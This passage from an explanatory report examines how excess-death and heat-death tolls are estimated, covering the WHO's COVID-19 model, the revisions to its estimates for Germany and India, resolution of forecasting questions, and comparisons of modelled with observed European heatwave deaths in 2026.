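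The reported toll adds up deaths individually attributed to COVID-19 by many countries with different rules. A death usually counted only if the patient had been tested or a doctor had recognised the disease. Seventy countries do not produce death certificates that give a cause, according to a WHO officer quoted in Taylor (2022), *Covid-19*. Estimating excess deaths does not require knowing each cause, but it does require knowing how many people died. In Puerto Rico, a working registry supplied that number. For COVID-19, only 100 of the WHO's 194 member states could supply national monthly death counts for even part of the pandemic.

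Two other groups published global estimates, both with higher central figures than the WHO's. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for 2020–2021, with an interval of 17.1 to 19.6 million, in Wang, Paulson and colleagues (2022), *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*. *The Economist* built a machine-learning model whose range was 12 to 22 million when *Nature* reported on it during the pandemic. The IHME's interval is the narrowest of the three and does not overlap with the WHO's.

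### How the WHO filled in the missing countries

Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues describe the method in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022). They began with a baseline for every country. Where a country had monthly death counts from before the pandemic, usually for 2015–2019, they fitted one curve to the yearly trend and another to the seasonal pattern, then extended both into 2020 and 2021. Where a country had only annual totals, they projected the total and divided it among the months using temperature, because deaths vary with the seasons.

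They then needed the actual number of deaths. For the 73 countries with complete monthly data, they subtracted the baseline from the recorded deaths. Another 27 countries had monthly data for part of the period, 10 had figures only for some regions or only for whole years, and 84 had no data.

For the 84, the researchers turned to the countries that did have data. In each month, they compared a country's actual deaths with its expected deaths, which gives a ratio, θ (theta). They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts θ from facts available for nearly every country. Some of these change from month to month: the reported COVID-19 death rate, the share of tests that came back positive, the strictness of restrictions, and the temperature. Others are fixed, such as the country's income group and its rates of diabetes and heart disease. The prediction for a country without data is then

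deaths in the month = expected deaths × θ

If a country would normally have 10,000 deaths in a month and the regression gives a θ of 1.2, the model estimates 12,000 deaths, of which 2,000 are excess. The reported toll still matters in a country that tests few people, because the regression uses it as one of several predictors of the true toll.

Countries with partial data needed an extra step. Switching abruptly from real counts to predictions could have created a false jump in the series, so the researchers multiplied every later prediction by the factor that made the formula match the last real count. For countries with only regional data, they assumed that each region's share of national deaths stayed roughly the same. If a province normally has 10% of a country's deaths and recorded 5,000 in a month, the national estimate is 50,000.

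To check the regression, the researchers removed each country with data in turn, predicted its deaths from the rest, and compared the prediction with the real count. The 95% intervals contained the real number about 92% of the time, close to the intended rate. The central prediction for a single country was typically off by about 10% of all deaths, which can be large relative to the excess. For example, if a country had 115,000 deaths when 100,000 were expected, the true excess would be 15,000. A prediction 10% too low would give 103,500 deaths and an excess of 3,500, while one 10% too high would give 126,500 deaths and an excess of 26,500.

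The check also covers only countries with data, most of which are in Europe and the Americas. The WHO had monthly figures for 6 of the 47 countries in its Africa region, and Knutson and colleagues ask readers to treat their estimates there with extreme caution. Msemburi and colleagues put excess deaths in the region at about 8 times the reported toll. Among African countries with real counts, the ratio of excess to reported deaths runs from about 1 in Tunisia to 12 in Egypt and more than 20 in Algeria, so regional ratios of 3, 8 and 15 are all believable.

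About two-thirds of the global excess comes from observed deaths. The other third, roughly 5 million deaths, comes from modelling and is nearly as large as the entire reported toll.

*The Economist* and the IHME use different methods to estimate excess deaths in countries without data. The magazine's model predicts excess deaths directly from 144 variables, using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. The IHME fitted its formula to the logarithm of the excess death rate. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so the formula cannot give a negative excess for a country without data, even if restrictions there prevented more deaths than the virus caused. Knutson and colleagues, who are competitors of the IHME, suspect that this also pushes up estimates that should be close to zero. It cannot fully explain the IHME's higher total,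 because the IHME's figures are also higher in Europe and the Americas, where most countries have real counts. The difference there must come largely from the baseline.

### Germany: how a curve added 73,000 deaths

Germany registers its deaths promptly and almost completely, so its excess deaths should have been among the easiest to estimate. In May 2022 the WHO estimated 195,000 for 2020–2021, with an interval of 161,000 to 229,000. Critics quickly pointed out that this was far above every earlier estimate. The figure in the World Mortality Dataset, a collection of national death counts, was 85,123. The University of Washington quotes Jon Wakefield, a statistician who worked on the WHO's model, as having realised "almost straight away" that there was a problem. His team cut the estimate to 122,000 (101,000 to 143,000).

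The problem began when the WHO scaled up Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018, although they needed no correction. It makes this adjustment for countries where it believes registration is incomplete. Because it did not raise the 2019 count in the same way, deaths appeared to dip that year.

The researchers then fitted a spline, a curve that bends to follow the data, to the annual totals. Beyond the last year of data, a spline like this continues in a straight line at its final slope. The false dip made the curve slope downwards in 2019, so it predicted falling deaths in 2020 and 2021, although deaths in Germany had been rising for years as the population aged. The baseline was therefore too low, which raised the estimate of excess deaths by the same amount.

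To see how much the choice of trend matters, suppose a country of about Germany's size had 920,000, 930,000, 940,000, 950,000 and 940,000 deaths in the five years before a pandemic, and then 1 million in each of the next two years.

- If the baseline is the five-year average, the two-year excess is 128,000.
- If it repeats the last normal year, the excess is 120,000.
- If it is a straight line through all five years, the excess is 86,000.
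- If it continues the final year's fall of 10,000 a year, the excess is 150,000.

All four analysts have the same death counts, but the highest estimate is 74% above the lowest. In the real case, the correction of 73,000 deaths was less than 4% of the roughly 1.9 million deaths Germany would expect in two normal years, but it removed 37% of the estimated excess.

It is less clear how much of the error came from the spline. Msemburi and colleagues report that a spline and a straight line gave similar results on the unadjusted German data, which would make the unnecessary adjustment the main cause. Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, fitted a spline to unadjusted data and found that the low 2019 count alone was enough to turn it downwards. His spline measured time in days and the WHO's in calendar years, which may explain the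 disagreement. On both accounts, the WHO's approach gave the final year too much influence.

Ferenci then tested the methods on simulated data, where he knew the right answer. He ran 1,000 simulations of death counts resembling Germany's, with random flu seasons and heatwaves. A plain average of earlier years did worst in almost every case. A straight line could do very well, but the result depended heavily on the year the line began. The WHO's method did badly with its original settings and much better when he made the spline stiffer. No method won in every situation, and he recommends plotting the baseline and looking at it before trusting any result. Doing so for Germany would have shown that the WHO's baseline turned downwards for no reason.

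Ageing also complicates estimates of excess deaths. *Excess mortality due to Covid-19*, a comparison of Germany, Sweden and Spain, notes that the number of Germans aged 80 and over rose by 20% between 2016 and 2020. Average deaths in those earlier years will therefore be too low a baseline for 2020, unless death rates at each age fell enough to compensate. *Estimating excess mortality in high-income countries during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) argues for adjusting explicitly for age, and criticises the WHO's spline for reacting strongly to short-term fluctuations. *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that three methods allowing for a trend over time gave similar results in every country it examined. The method without a trend gave higher estimates than the others in Italy, Poland and the United States, and lower ones in Sweden, Israel and Norway.

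The German figure later changed again. Rockenfeller, Günther and Mörl (2023), in *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration*, found 101,505 in the WHO's public dataset, a number that appears in none of the WHO papers they checked. Their own estimate for Germany is far below everyone else's, but that does not affect what they found in the dataset. The WHO's first interval, 161,000 to 229,000, contains neither of its later estimates. As with Hurricane Maria, the interval did not account for the possibility that the baseline was wrong.

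### India: 480,000 or several million

India's dispute was more about missing death counts than about the baseline. India's official toll for 2020–2021 was about 480,000, according to the news site The South First. The WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there (interval 3.31 to 6.45 million), nearly a third of its global total.

The WHO had no national death count for India when it made this estimate, only monthly death registrations from up to 17 of the 36 states and union territories. Some came from official reports and others from journalists' freedom-of-information requests. Knutson and colleagues scaled the registrations up using each state's usual share of national deaths. For the last three months of 2021 they had figures only from Tamil Nadu. Those figures looked too high, so the team discarded them and extrapolated from earlier months.

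The weak point is the assumption that the reporting states' share of national deaths stayed the same during the pandemic. Suppose those states normally have 60% of India's deaths, and they register 900,000 in one month of the Delta wave. The national estimate is then 1.5 million. But if the wave hit those states harder than the others and raised their share to 65% that month, the correct figure is about 1.38 million. Knutson and colleagues say they could not check whether the shares had stayed the same.

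The Indian government objected before and after publication. The WHO had planned to release its figures in January 2022 but delayed them repeatedly while it answered India's complaints, according to BuzzFeed News' *The WHO Has Nearly Tripled Its Estimate Of The Pandemic's Death Toll*. The government questioned the "validity and robustness of the models", as quoted by Scroll, an Indian news site. It also contested a study in the *Lancet* that put India's excess above 4 million. Some of this criticism was fair, given how much rested on an untested assumption. It would have been stronger if the WHO had estimated India's deaths with the regression it used for countries without data, but most of the Indian estimate came from deaths that Indian states had registered.

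In May 2025 the Indian government released its registration data for 2021. India registered 10.2 million deaths in 2021, 26% more than in 2020 (Salvatore, Wahl and Mukherjee, 2025, *India's death toll in 2021 during the COVID-19 pandemic*). The increase was about 2.1 million deaths, while the official COVID-19 toll for 2021 was 335,004.

Some of the increase could be due to better registration. The share of deaths that India registers rose from about 72.5% in 2014 to 99.4% in 2024, according to The Indian Express' *An Expert Explains*, so the count can go up without any more people dying. But registrations had grown by only 2% to 10% a year between 2016 and 2020, according to the news site The Wire, and by 2020 there was little room left for improvement. Official estimates put completeness above 95% in every year from 2019 and at 99% in 2021, according to Hindustan Times' *Half of medically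 certified deaths in 2024 due to heart, lung diseases*.

India also runs a sample survey of deaths, which does not depend on families registering them. Scroll compared 2020–2021 with 2018–2019 in both systems and found 3.7 million excess deaths in the registration data but 1.9 million in the survey. For 2020 alone, *Large and unequal life expectancy declines during the COVID-19 pandemic in India* used a large household health survey and found that mortality in its subsample was 17% higher in the pandemic months of 2020 than in 2019. If the rest of India had the same increase, there were 1.19 million excess deaths that year, about 1.5 times the WHO's figure.

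| Measure for India | Period | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 toll | 2020–2021 | About 480,000 |
| Medical certificates recording COVID-19 | 2020–2021 | About 574,000 |
| Sample survey, excess over 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 1.9 million |
| Registered deaths, excess over 2018–2019 | 2020–2021 | 3.7 million |
| WHO model | 2020–2021 | 4.74 million (3.31–6.45 million) |
| Household health survey | 2020 only | 1.19 million |

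The 3.7 million is probably too high, because India registered less than 90% of its deaths in 2018 and better registration since then is counted as extra deaths. The survey's 1.9 million may be too low. Its death rate for 2020 was 6 per thousand, the same as in 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Deaths in India remain above pre-Covid rate, fertility rate below replacement*. That would mean the first year of the pandemic had no effect on mortality in India. The journal The India Forum (2025) decided against using the survey in its own estimate.

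A rough calculation shows that most of the gap depends on how many excess deaths there were in 2020. If registration was 99% complete in 2021, about 10.3 million people died that year. If it was 95% complete in 2020, the lowest the official estimates allow, the 8.1 million registered deaths imply about 8.5 million in all. So deaths rose by at least 1.8 million. If 2020 was a normal year, 1.8 million is roughly the whole excess, close to the survey's result. But if 2020 already had 1.2 million excess deaths, 2021 had 3 million (1.8 million plus 1.2 million), and the two-year total was 4.2 million. Allowing for ordinary growth in the number of deaths would lower these totals a little.

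On this evidence the WHO's central estimate may be somewhat too high, but it is much closer to the true number of deaths than the official toll of 480,000. Even the lowest reading of the government's own data is nearly four times that toll. Doctors certify less than a quarter of India's registered deaths, yet their certificates record 160,618 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 413,580 in 2021, which together exceed the official toll. Multiplying the certified deaths by four would be a mistake, because COVID-19 deaths are probably overrepresented among deaths that a doctor attended. The government has still been reluctant to change its position, as Kumar et al. (2026) note.

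### What an excess figure mixes together

Excess deaths are a net count. During the pandemic they included deaths from the infection, diagnosed or not, and deaths that occurred because hospitals were full or people avoided them. Restrictions also prevented some deaths, mainly from influenza, other infections and road accidents, which lowered the excess. If the virus killed 10,000 people in a country, disrupted care killed 1,500 and restrictions saved 2,500, the excess would be 9,000, which is fewer than the virus killed.

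Knutson and colleagues estimate that excess deaths over the two years were negative in Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, China and Vietnam, meaning that more deaths were prevented than added. In France the excess was smaller than the reported COVID-19 toll, and in the UK the two were almost equal, with 148,897 excess deaths and 150,142 reported. So in a country with good testing, a reported toll above the excess does not necessarily mean that doctors over-diagnosed COVID-19.

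Excess deaths also include deaths from events unrelated to the virus. Armenia fought a war in 2020, so only part of its excess that year was due to the pandemic. *The Economist* left out data from places that entered large conflicts and the IHME adjusted for heatwaves, but the WHO did neither. These choices are all defensible, but they change the estimates for the countries affected.

Msemburi and colleagues argue that in many countries the infection itself caused most of the excess, though they do not estimate how much each cause contributed. They note that places where the virus hardly spread, such as Australia throughout the period or Mongolia and Uruguay in 2020, had little or no excess mortality. If restrictions alone had killed many people, deaths should have risen in those places too. This is a good argument against the idea that lockdowns caused most of the excess. It is less useful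 for judging how many people died because hospitals were overwhelmed, since hospitals fill up only where the virus spreads. It also cannot rule out deaths that take longer than two years to appear, such as those from cancers that doctors would normally have caught earlier.

The mix of direct and indirect deaths matters more when the total is known more precisely. The WHO's interval for India is about 3 million deaths wide, so the share of indirect deaths is a secondary problem there. Its interval for the United States is only about 90,000 deaths wide, and a resolver who had to separate deaths from infection and deaths from disrupted care could easily face a dispute over more deaths than that.

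### Three questions that resolved

During the pandemic, forecasters on Metaculus predicted both confirmed deaths and excess deaths. Metaculus' *What will be the total number of confirmed COVID-19 deaths globally* (2020) asked for the number by the end of 2021. Metaculus' *How many excess deaths will the United States experience during COVID-19* (2021) covered 8 March 2020 to 31 December 2021. *What will be The Economist's estimated global excess deaths due to COVID-19*, by literallytrevor (2021), asked for the magazine's figure on 1 January 2023.

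| Question | Forecasters | Community forecast | Resolved at | Date resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed deaths worldwide by the end of 2021 | 78 | 5.52 million | 5.45 million | 5 January 2022 |
| US excess deaths, March 2020 to December 2021 | 53 | 892,100 | 961,328 | 22 February 2022 |
| *The Economist*'s global excess estimate | 37 | 21.5 million | 21 million | 1 January 2023 |

The Metaculus question on confirmed deaths resolved at 5.45 million five days after the period ended, and forecasters were within 2% of that figure. The WHO's tally for the same date is 5.42 million, so the choice between tallies of confirmed deaths hardly mattered. But the 5.45 million counts only the deaths that governments reported. The WHO's estimate of how many people the pandemic had killed is nearly three times as high.

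Two good estimates of US excess deaths differ even though the country registers deaths reliably. The WHO's figure is 932,458, about 29,000 below the one used to resolve the US question, although the WHO's period began more than two months earlier. Late registrations are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would add deaths to the WHO's later count. Most of the gap probably comes from the baseline. The gap is small beside the forecasters' error of 69,000, and it would change scores only slightly on a question that asks for a number. But a question asking whether excess deaths would pass 950,000 would have resolved Yes on the figure Metaculus used and No on the WHO's.

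The third question named *The Economist* in its title, which settled whose estimate to use. This mattered because the WHO's and the IHME's published estimates stopped at the end of 2021, and the WHO's total for that period was well below the IHME's. The resolver only had to look up one number on one day. But forecasters were predicting the output of a particular model, so anyone who forecast a lower number because they believed the model overstated deaths in countries without data would have lost points even if they were right about the deaths.

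The question's title named *The Economist* but did not specify which version of its estimate to use. The magazine retrained its model every day on the latest data and replaced the old estimates, including those for earlier dates. "The estimate on 1 January 2023" could mean the figure on the website that day or the model's later estimate of deaths up to that day. The question resolved on 1 January 2023 itself, so the first reading applied in practice, and later revisions could not affect the result. The title also left out the range around the estimate. In the earlier figures that *Nature* reported, this range was 10 million deaths wide, so a difference of half a million between forecast and result is almost no evidence of how well forecasters understood the pandemic.

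If a question names an estimator without fixing a date, a revised estimate can change the answer even though the actual number of deaths hasn't changed. Rockenfeller and colleagues give Germany's reported COVID-19 toll for 2020–2021 as 115,537. Suppose a question had asked whether the WHO's estimate of excess deaths in Germany for the same period was higher than that. The answer would be Yes using the WHO's May 2022 figure (195,000) or the one in the December 2022 paper (122,000), but No using the 101,505 in the WHO's dataset by August 2023.

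India's government did not publish its registration data for 2021 until May 2025, more than three years after the year ended. A question about India's excess deaths that closed in 2022 would have had to rely on estimates from the WHO, the IHME or *The Economist*, all made without a national count for 2021. A question that waited for the registration data would still have needed a rule for calculating excess deaths from the 10.2 million registered deaths.

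## European heatwaves: modelled deaths checked against observed deaths

Most of the WHO's estimates for countries without death counts are hard to check, because the missing counts may never appear. Heatwaves are a better test of modelling, because researchers can estimate the toll from temperatures alone within a couple of weeks, and statisticians can later compare the estimate with registered deaths. Several European countries made this comparison in the summer of 2026. In Germany and Britain, the modelled and observed tolls for the June heatwave were similar. But in England the observed toll for the May heatwave was over a third higher than the modelled one, and in 2025 a model estimated twice as many heat deaths as officials later observed.

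### Why death certificates miss most heat deaths

Heatstroke has its own code in the International Classification of Diseases, but most people who die because of a heatwave don't die of heatstroke. Keeping cool strains the heart and kidneys, so a hot week can bring on a heart attack or kidney failure in somebody who was already ill. The doctor then usually gives the chronic disease as the main cause of death (Barnes, Clarke and colleagues, 2026, *Climate change increases heat-health risks from 2026’s May and June heatwaves*).

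The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which monitors heat deaths in England, estimated that 1,504 people died because of heat in the summer of 2025. Its *Heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026) groups the extra deaths by the cause on the death certificate, with 409 from circulatory disease, 344 from cancer and 254 from dementia. A certificate that gives cancer as the cause would not lead a reader to suspect heat. The agency suggests that heat may delay cancer treatment, and that some medicines make it harder for the body to control its temperature.

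Some authorities still publish counts based on death certificates. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), an explainer from a climate news site, cites public health data showing 29 deaths from heat-related illness in New Jersey and three in New York after a US heatwave in July 2026. These counts of named cases have the same weakness as Puerto Rico's count of 64.

Garyfallos Konstantinoudis of Imperial College London, who worked on the British model, told Carbon Brief that there is "no ground truth" for heat deaths. Registries count deaths, but the number due to heat is always an estimate. When modelled and observed tolls agree, each supports the other, though both could still be wrong.

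### From temperatures to deaths

Barnes and colleagues used an exposure–response model for England and Wales, the kind researchers also use for air pollution, including pollution from data centres. They started with the mean temperature on each day of the heatwave in 34,753 small areas, each with 1,000 to 3,000 residents.

To convert temperature into risk, they then used curves that other researchers had fitted to daily deaths and temperatures from 2000 to 2019, with a separate curve for each area and each of four age groups. In most places the curve is U-shaped, because deaths rise in both cold and hot weather. The bottom of the U is the minimum mortality temperature, at which the relative risk is 1. In France it is a daily high of about 20°C, according to Callahan and Dessler's *Guest post* (Carbon Brief, 2026). Fitting such a curve also means removing seasonal patterns and long-term trends,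 because otherwise deaths from winter flu would look like an effect of cold.

Heat also kills with a lag, so somebody may fall ill on a hot Tuesday and die on Thursday, when the weather has cooled. A lagged model therefore estimates the effect of each hot day on deaths that day and on several days afterwards. For example, a day at 27°C might multiply the risk of death by 1.10 on the day itself, 1.08 on the next day and 1.05 on the day after. Multiplying these gives a relative risk of about 1.25 for the hot day's total effect over the three days.

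Researchers must also choose a temperature above which deaths count as heat deaths. If they choose the minimum mortality temperature, at which the death rate is lowest, even a pleasant day a few degrees warmer adds a few deaths to the toll. A model that counts only very hot days would give a lower toll. Callahan and Dessler instead compared the temperatures of June 2026 with the 1980–2025 average for the same dates, so their toll leaves out the heat deaths of an ordinary June.

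The last step converts the relative risk (RR) on each day into deaths, using the same attributable fraction as in the power-cut example:

heat deaths on a day = (RR − 1) / RR × deaths on that day

In an invented city with about 100 deaths a day, four hot days might look like this:

| Day | Mean temperature | Relative risk | Attributable fraction | Heat deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22°C | 1.04 | 3.8% | 3.8 |
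| 2 | 25°C | 1.12 | 10.7% | 10.7 |
| 3 | 27°C | 1.25 | 20.0% | 20.0 |
| 4 | 24°C | 1.08 | 7.4% | 7.4 |
| Total | | | | 42 |

Barnes and colleagues did this calculation for each area and age group and added up the results. They did not yet know how many people had died in the summer of 2026, so they used the average daily death rate for 2023, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate deaths. If 100 people die on a normal day and the relative risk is 1.25, then 125 die on the hot day, and heat killed 25 of them. Taking 20% of 100 instead of 125 gives only 20. Correcting this would raise the toll over the four days above from 42 to 49. But the annual average includes winter, when more people die, so it is probably too high for a normal day in June, which partly offsets the underestimate.

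Other assumptions are harder to check from the calculation. The curve describes how people responded to heat between 2000 and 2019. If they have since bought fans or begun to heed warnings, the model will overestimate deaths. The model also uses the same curve in every month, although some earlier studies found that heat early in the season is more dangerous because people have not yet adjusted. Barnes and colleagues warned that their toll for May could be too low for this reason.

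### The 2026 tolls by method

UKHSA's *Interim heat mortality monitoring report, England* (2026), which is based on registered deaths, appeared on 30 July, about two weeks after the modelled estimate. UKHSA defines a heat episode as a run of days on which the average temperature in central England is at least 20°C, plus one day on either side. The report compares daily deaths during the episode with the average over the 14 days before and the 14 days after, leaving out any other hot spells.

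| Place | Dates (2026) | Method | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 21–29 May | Model | 553 | 426–704 |
| England | 24–27 May | Excess deaths | 753 | 529–977 |
| England and Wales | 18–28 June | Model | 2,183 | 1,582–2,724 |
| England | 21–28 June | Excess deaths | 2,124 | 1,758–2,491 |
| Germany | 22–28 June | Model | 5,120 | Not given |
| Germany | 22–28 June | Excess deaths | 5,753 | Not given |
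| France | 12–29 June | Model | 2,766 | Not given |
| France | 22–28 June | Excess deaths | 2,025 | Not given |
| 27 European countries | 22–28 June | Excess deaths | 10,650 | Not given |

The figures for Germany, France and the 27 countries come from Carbon Brief's collection of published tolls. Germany offers the cleanest comparison, because the modelled and observed figures cover the same place and seven days. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, published the modelled toll on 9 July. Five days later Destatis, the federal statistics agency, reported 23,932 deaths in that week, 5,753 more than the 2022–25 average of 18,179 for the same week.

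An error in the baseline could explain the gap of 633 deaths, just as a baseline error led the WHO to misestimate Germany's excess deaths during the pandemic. A baseline 3.5% higher would close the gap. If expected deaths in Germany rise by 1% a year as the population ages, an average of 2022–25 would be about 2.5% too low for 2026, which would account for about 450 of the 633 deaths.

The two methods also seem to agree in France. Their totals differ, but the modelled 2,766 deaths cover 18 days and the official 2,025 cover seven. Callahan and Dessler's modelled daily toll peaked at almost 300 on 24 and 25 June, so the model gives fewer than 2,100 deaths for the official week. Its count for that week is probably somewhat below the official one, because the toll on other days was below the peak.

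In Britain the totals are even closer, but this is partly luck, because they cover different places and dates. The model's two tolls add up to 2,736 and UKHSA's to 2,877, a difference of 5%. Antonio Gasparrini, who worked on the model at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, called the results "spectacularly close".

The model's figures include 30 deaths in Wales in May and 98 in June. Without Wales, the model gives about 523 deaths in England in May and 2,085 in June. UKHSA's figure is 2% higher for June but 44% higher for May, even though its May figure covers four days and the model's covers nine. The uncertainty intervals for May overlap, so chance could explain some of the gap.

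Barnes and colleagues gave a more interesting explanation before the observed figures existed. The record May heat followed unusually cool weather, and a curve that treats May like August would miss any extra danger from that. If the extra danger is real, the model will tend to underestimate deaths in early heatwaves even if it is accurate on average.

The observed figures also have problems. Temperatures in England were already rising on 22 May and stayed high until 28 May, so UKHSA's baseline for the May episode includes a few warm days, which makes the baseline too high and the toll too low. But if the heat killed people who would otherwise have died in early June, deaths in the following fortnight would be unusually low, which would make the baseline too low and the toll too high. For the June episode, UKHSA could calculate the baseline only from the 14 days beforehand, because too few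 ordinary days had passed since.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) said that the modelled figures also can't separate deaths caused by heat from deaths brought forward by days or weeks. UKHSA publishes estimates of years of life lost, but these don't solve the problem because they assume that victims had the normal life expectancy for their age. For 2025 it estimated 5,109 years lost among people aged 75 to 84, or about 11 years per death. If the victims were much frailer than other people their age, the true loss was smaller.

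### How the first figures grew

The early tolls based on registered deaths were mostly too low. On 28 June the French public health agency reported 1,000 excess deaths for 22–27 June. On 3 July it reported 2,025 for 22–28 June. The second figure covers one more day, but Callahan and Dessler modelled fewer than 300 deaths on the worst day, so most of the increase must have come from late registrations. The Dutch figure for the same week rose by 20%, from 480 to 577, as more deaths entered the statistics.

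The change was largest for Europe as a whole. On 29 June the WHO put excess deaths at 1,300 for 21–28 June. By 13 July the monitoring network EuroMOMO put them at 10,650 across 27 countries for 22–28 June. The second figure isn't strictly a revision of the first, because they come from different organisations and may not cover the same countries. But anyone who on 29 June had settled a question about whether European deaths reached 5,000 would have resolved it No, and two weeks later the evidence pointed clearly to Yes.

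UKHSA tried to avoid this problem by scaling up its count to correct for registration delay, based on the share of deaths normally registered after the same number of days in earlier years. If 80% of a day's deaths are usually registered by then, and the registry holds 1,200, the corrected count is 1,500. The method assumes that deaths in 2026 were registered at the usual speed. UKHSA will publish final figures, without this correction, in early 2027.

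Late death registrations don't change a modelled toll, and researchers can calculate one from a weather forecast before the heatwave begins. Models are therefore useful for a question that closes soon after an event, as long as the curve relating temperature to deaths is accurate.

### The objection from Oxford

In July 2026 a group of Oxford academics argued in a blog post that the modelled British toll did not show up in the Office for National Statistics' provisional death figures. Carbon Brief quotes the post via the British broadcaster GB News. "Models explore possibilities; surveillance tells us what happened", the academics wrote, and they thought researchers should investigate the data before trusting the model when the two disagree. The Spectator's *Have heatwaves really killed 2,700 people?* (2026) made a similar complaint, calling the figure "a guess, not a body count".

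Konstantinoudis replied that people should wait for UKHSA's analysis of observed deaths. He said the method had "consistently delivered comparable results" for past heatwaves. The provisional national figures also cover whole weeks, so they mix hot days with ordinary ones. UKHSA looks at the days of the heat episode.

The critics had appealed to surveillance to dispute this toll, but UKHSA's interim surveillance figures showed slightly more deaths than the model. Konstantinoudis's claim about the method's record is still too generous. Before the heatwave of 19–22 June 2025, he and his colleagues estimated 570 deaths in England and Wales, in *Real-time forecast of heat-related excess mortality during the 19-22 June 2025 heatwave* (2025). UKHSA later observed 253 in England (interval 35 to 470).

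The Spectator's best evidence came from the whole summer of 2025. UKHSA's own model, based on the summers of 2020 to 2024, gave 3,039 heat deaths in England, but UKHSA observed 1,504. The intervals, 2,731 to 3,293 for the model and 936 to 2,072 for the observed deaths, do not overlap. The model also gave more deaths than UKHSA observed in each of the five heat episodes, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

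UKHSA doubts that flaws in its model alone caused the gap, and suggests that heat alerts and better planning saved lives. It also thinks a warm spring may have led people to take precautions early. It has no evidence to tell these explanations apart. The warm-spring explanation is consistent with 2026, when a cool spell preceded the May heatwave and more people died than the model predicted, but two summers are too few to show that the earlier weather made the difference.

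One of the Spectator's other points is weaker. Clair Barnes, the lead researcher, had said she would be thrilled if the estimates led people to change their behaviour and then turned out to be too high, and the magazine took this as an admission that accuracy was not the point. A warning can prevent the deaths it forecasts, which makes the accuracy of forecasts hard to judge. But the researchers published this estimate after both heatwaves had ended, so it couldn't have reduced the death toll of either.

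Where the two methods can be compared, the modelled toll ranges from about 0.7 times the observed toll (May 2026) to more than twice it (June 2025). For Germany, and for Britain in June 2026, the two tolls are within about 10% of each other. A modelled toll is therefore good evidence of whether a heatwave killed hundreds or thousands of people, but poor evidence of whether it killed more than 600. The published intervals reflect uncertainty about the curve relating temperature to deaths, but they allow for little or no change in how people respond to heat, so a resolver should treat them as too narrow.

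### How many of the deaths did climate change cause?

Researchers can also ask how many of the heat deaths would have been avoided in a cooler climate. They estimate how much human-caused warming has raised local temperatures, subtract that amount from the observed temperatures, and recalculate the deaths with the same curve. The difference between the two tolls is the number of deaths they attribute to climate change.

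In the invented city above, suppose warming added 1.5°C to each of the four days. Without it, the temperatures would have been 20.5°C, 23.5°C, 25.5°C and 22.5°C, and the curve might give relative risks of 1.02, 1.07, 1.15 and 1.05. The toll would fall from 42 to about 26, so climate change would account for 16 deaths, or 37% of the total.

The first study to estimate how many deaths in a particular heatwave were due to human influence on the climate appeared in 2016. It looked at the summer of 2003, when heat killed tens of thousands of people across Europe. According to Carbon Brief, it attributed 506 of 735 heat deaths in Paris (69%) and 64 of 315 in London (20%) to human influence.

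Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025) estimated 24,404 heat deaths (interval 21,968 to 26,806) in the summer of 2025 and attributed 68% of them, about 16,500, to climate change. The cities hold roughly 30% of Europe's population. The estimate is entirely modelled because the researchers had no death counts for that summer.

The later British data suggest that the study's estimate may be too high. The study gives 1,687 heat deaths for the 135 British cities it covers, which have about 26.5 million people. UKHSA observed 1,504 in all of England, which has more than twice as many people. Part of the difference arises because the study counts every day above the minimum mortality temperature, while UKHSA counted only 27 hot days. Still, some of the overestimate in England's own model probably applies here too.

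The share attributed to climate change depends on other choices too. When the Grantham researchers used only observed warming trends, leaving out climate models that tend to underestimate warming in Europe, the share rose from 68% to 77%. When they included deaths from cool summer days, it fell to 41%. Warming prevented some of those deaths by bringing some cool days closer to the temperature at which fewest people die. The 16,500 figure is a gross count of the deaths warming caused through heat. Subtracting the cold deaths that warming prevented gives a net count of about 11,800.

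A deadlier heatwave can have a smaller share of its deaths attributed to climate change, as happened in Britain in 2026. Barnes and colleagues attributed 59% of the May deaths to climate change, but only 38% of the June deaths. Without the added warming, the May days would have been fairly mild and few people would have died of heat. The June heatwave was so extreme that it would have killed many people anyway. Climate change still accounted for more deaths in June (825) than in May (327).

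These shares depend on the shape of the curve but not on the assumed daily death rate, which cancels out when one modelled toll is divided by the other. Any error in the first step also affects the number of deaths. If the model missed deaths in May because people hadn't adjusted to heat, 327 is probably too low as well, even if 59% is right.

### Why the fraction cannot identify the victims

An attributable fraction of 38% compares two death totals, and very different things could have happened to individuals while those totals stayed the same. Nobody can therefore use it to pick out the 825 people whom climate change killed in June, or to conclude that climate change was 38% responsible for each death.

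The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins set out this problem in 1988. Suppose 100 people in a town would die in a normal week, and 125 die in a hot one. The attributable fraction is 25/125, or 20%. The heat may have killed 25 people who would otherwise have survived the week and had no effect on the other 100. Or it may have contributed to all 125 deaths, 100 of them among people who would otherwise have died a day or two later in the same week. The weekly death counts are the same in both cases, so no analysis of those counts can distinguish them.

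Greenland and Robins therefore separated two quantities that people often confuse. One is the share of deaths that would not have happened during the period if there had been no exposure, which is 20% in both versions of the example. The other is the share of deaths in which the exposure played a causal role, which could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. Finding it requires knowing how heat acts on each person's body. Daily counts would help a little, because they could show deaths moved from Thursday to Wednesday, but not deaths moved by a few hours.

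The same limit would apply to an AI system that made an existing danger worse. If a faulty AI controller let the temperature in care homes rise by 2°C during a heatwave, researchers could estimate the additional deaths by running the curve with and without the extra heat. The estimate would give a death toll but would not identify the victims. A coroner who examined each case could not identify them either, because a resident who died at 33°C might also have died at 31°C, and nothing in the body would show whether the extra heat caused the death.

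## Power cuts and hospital cyberattacks: deaths through failed services

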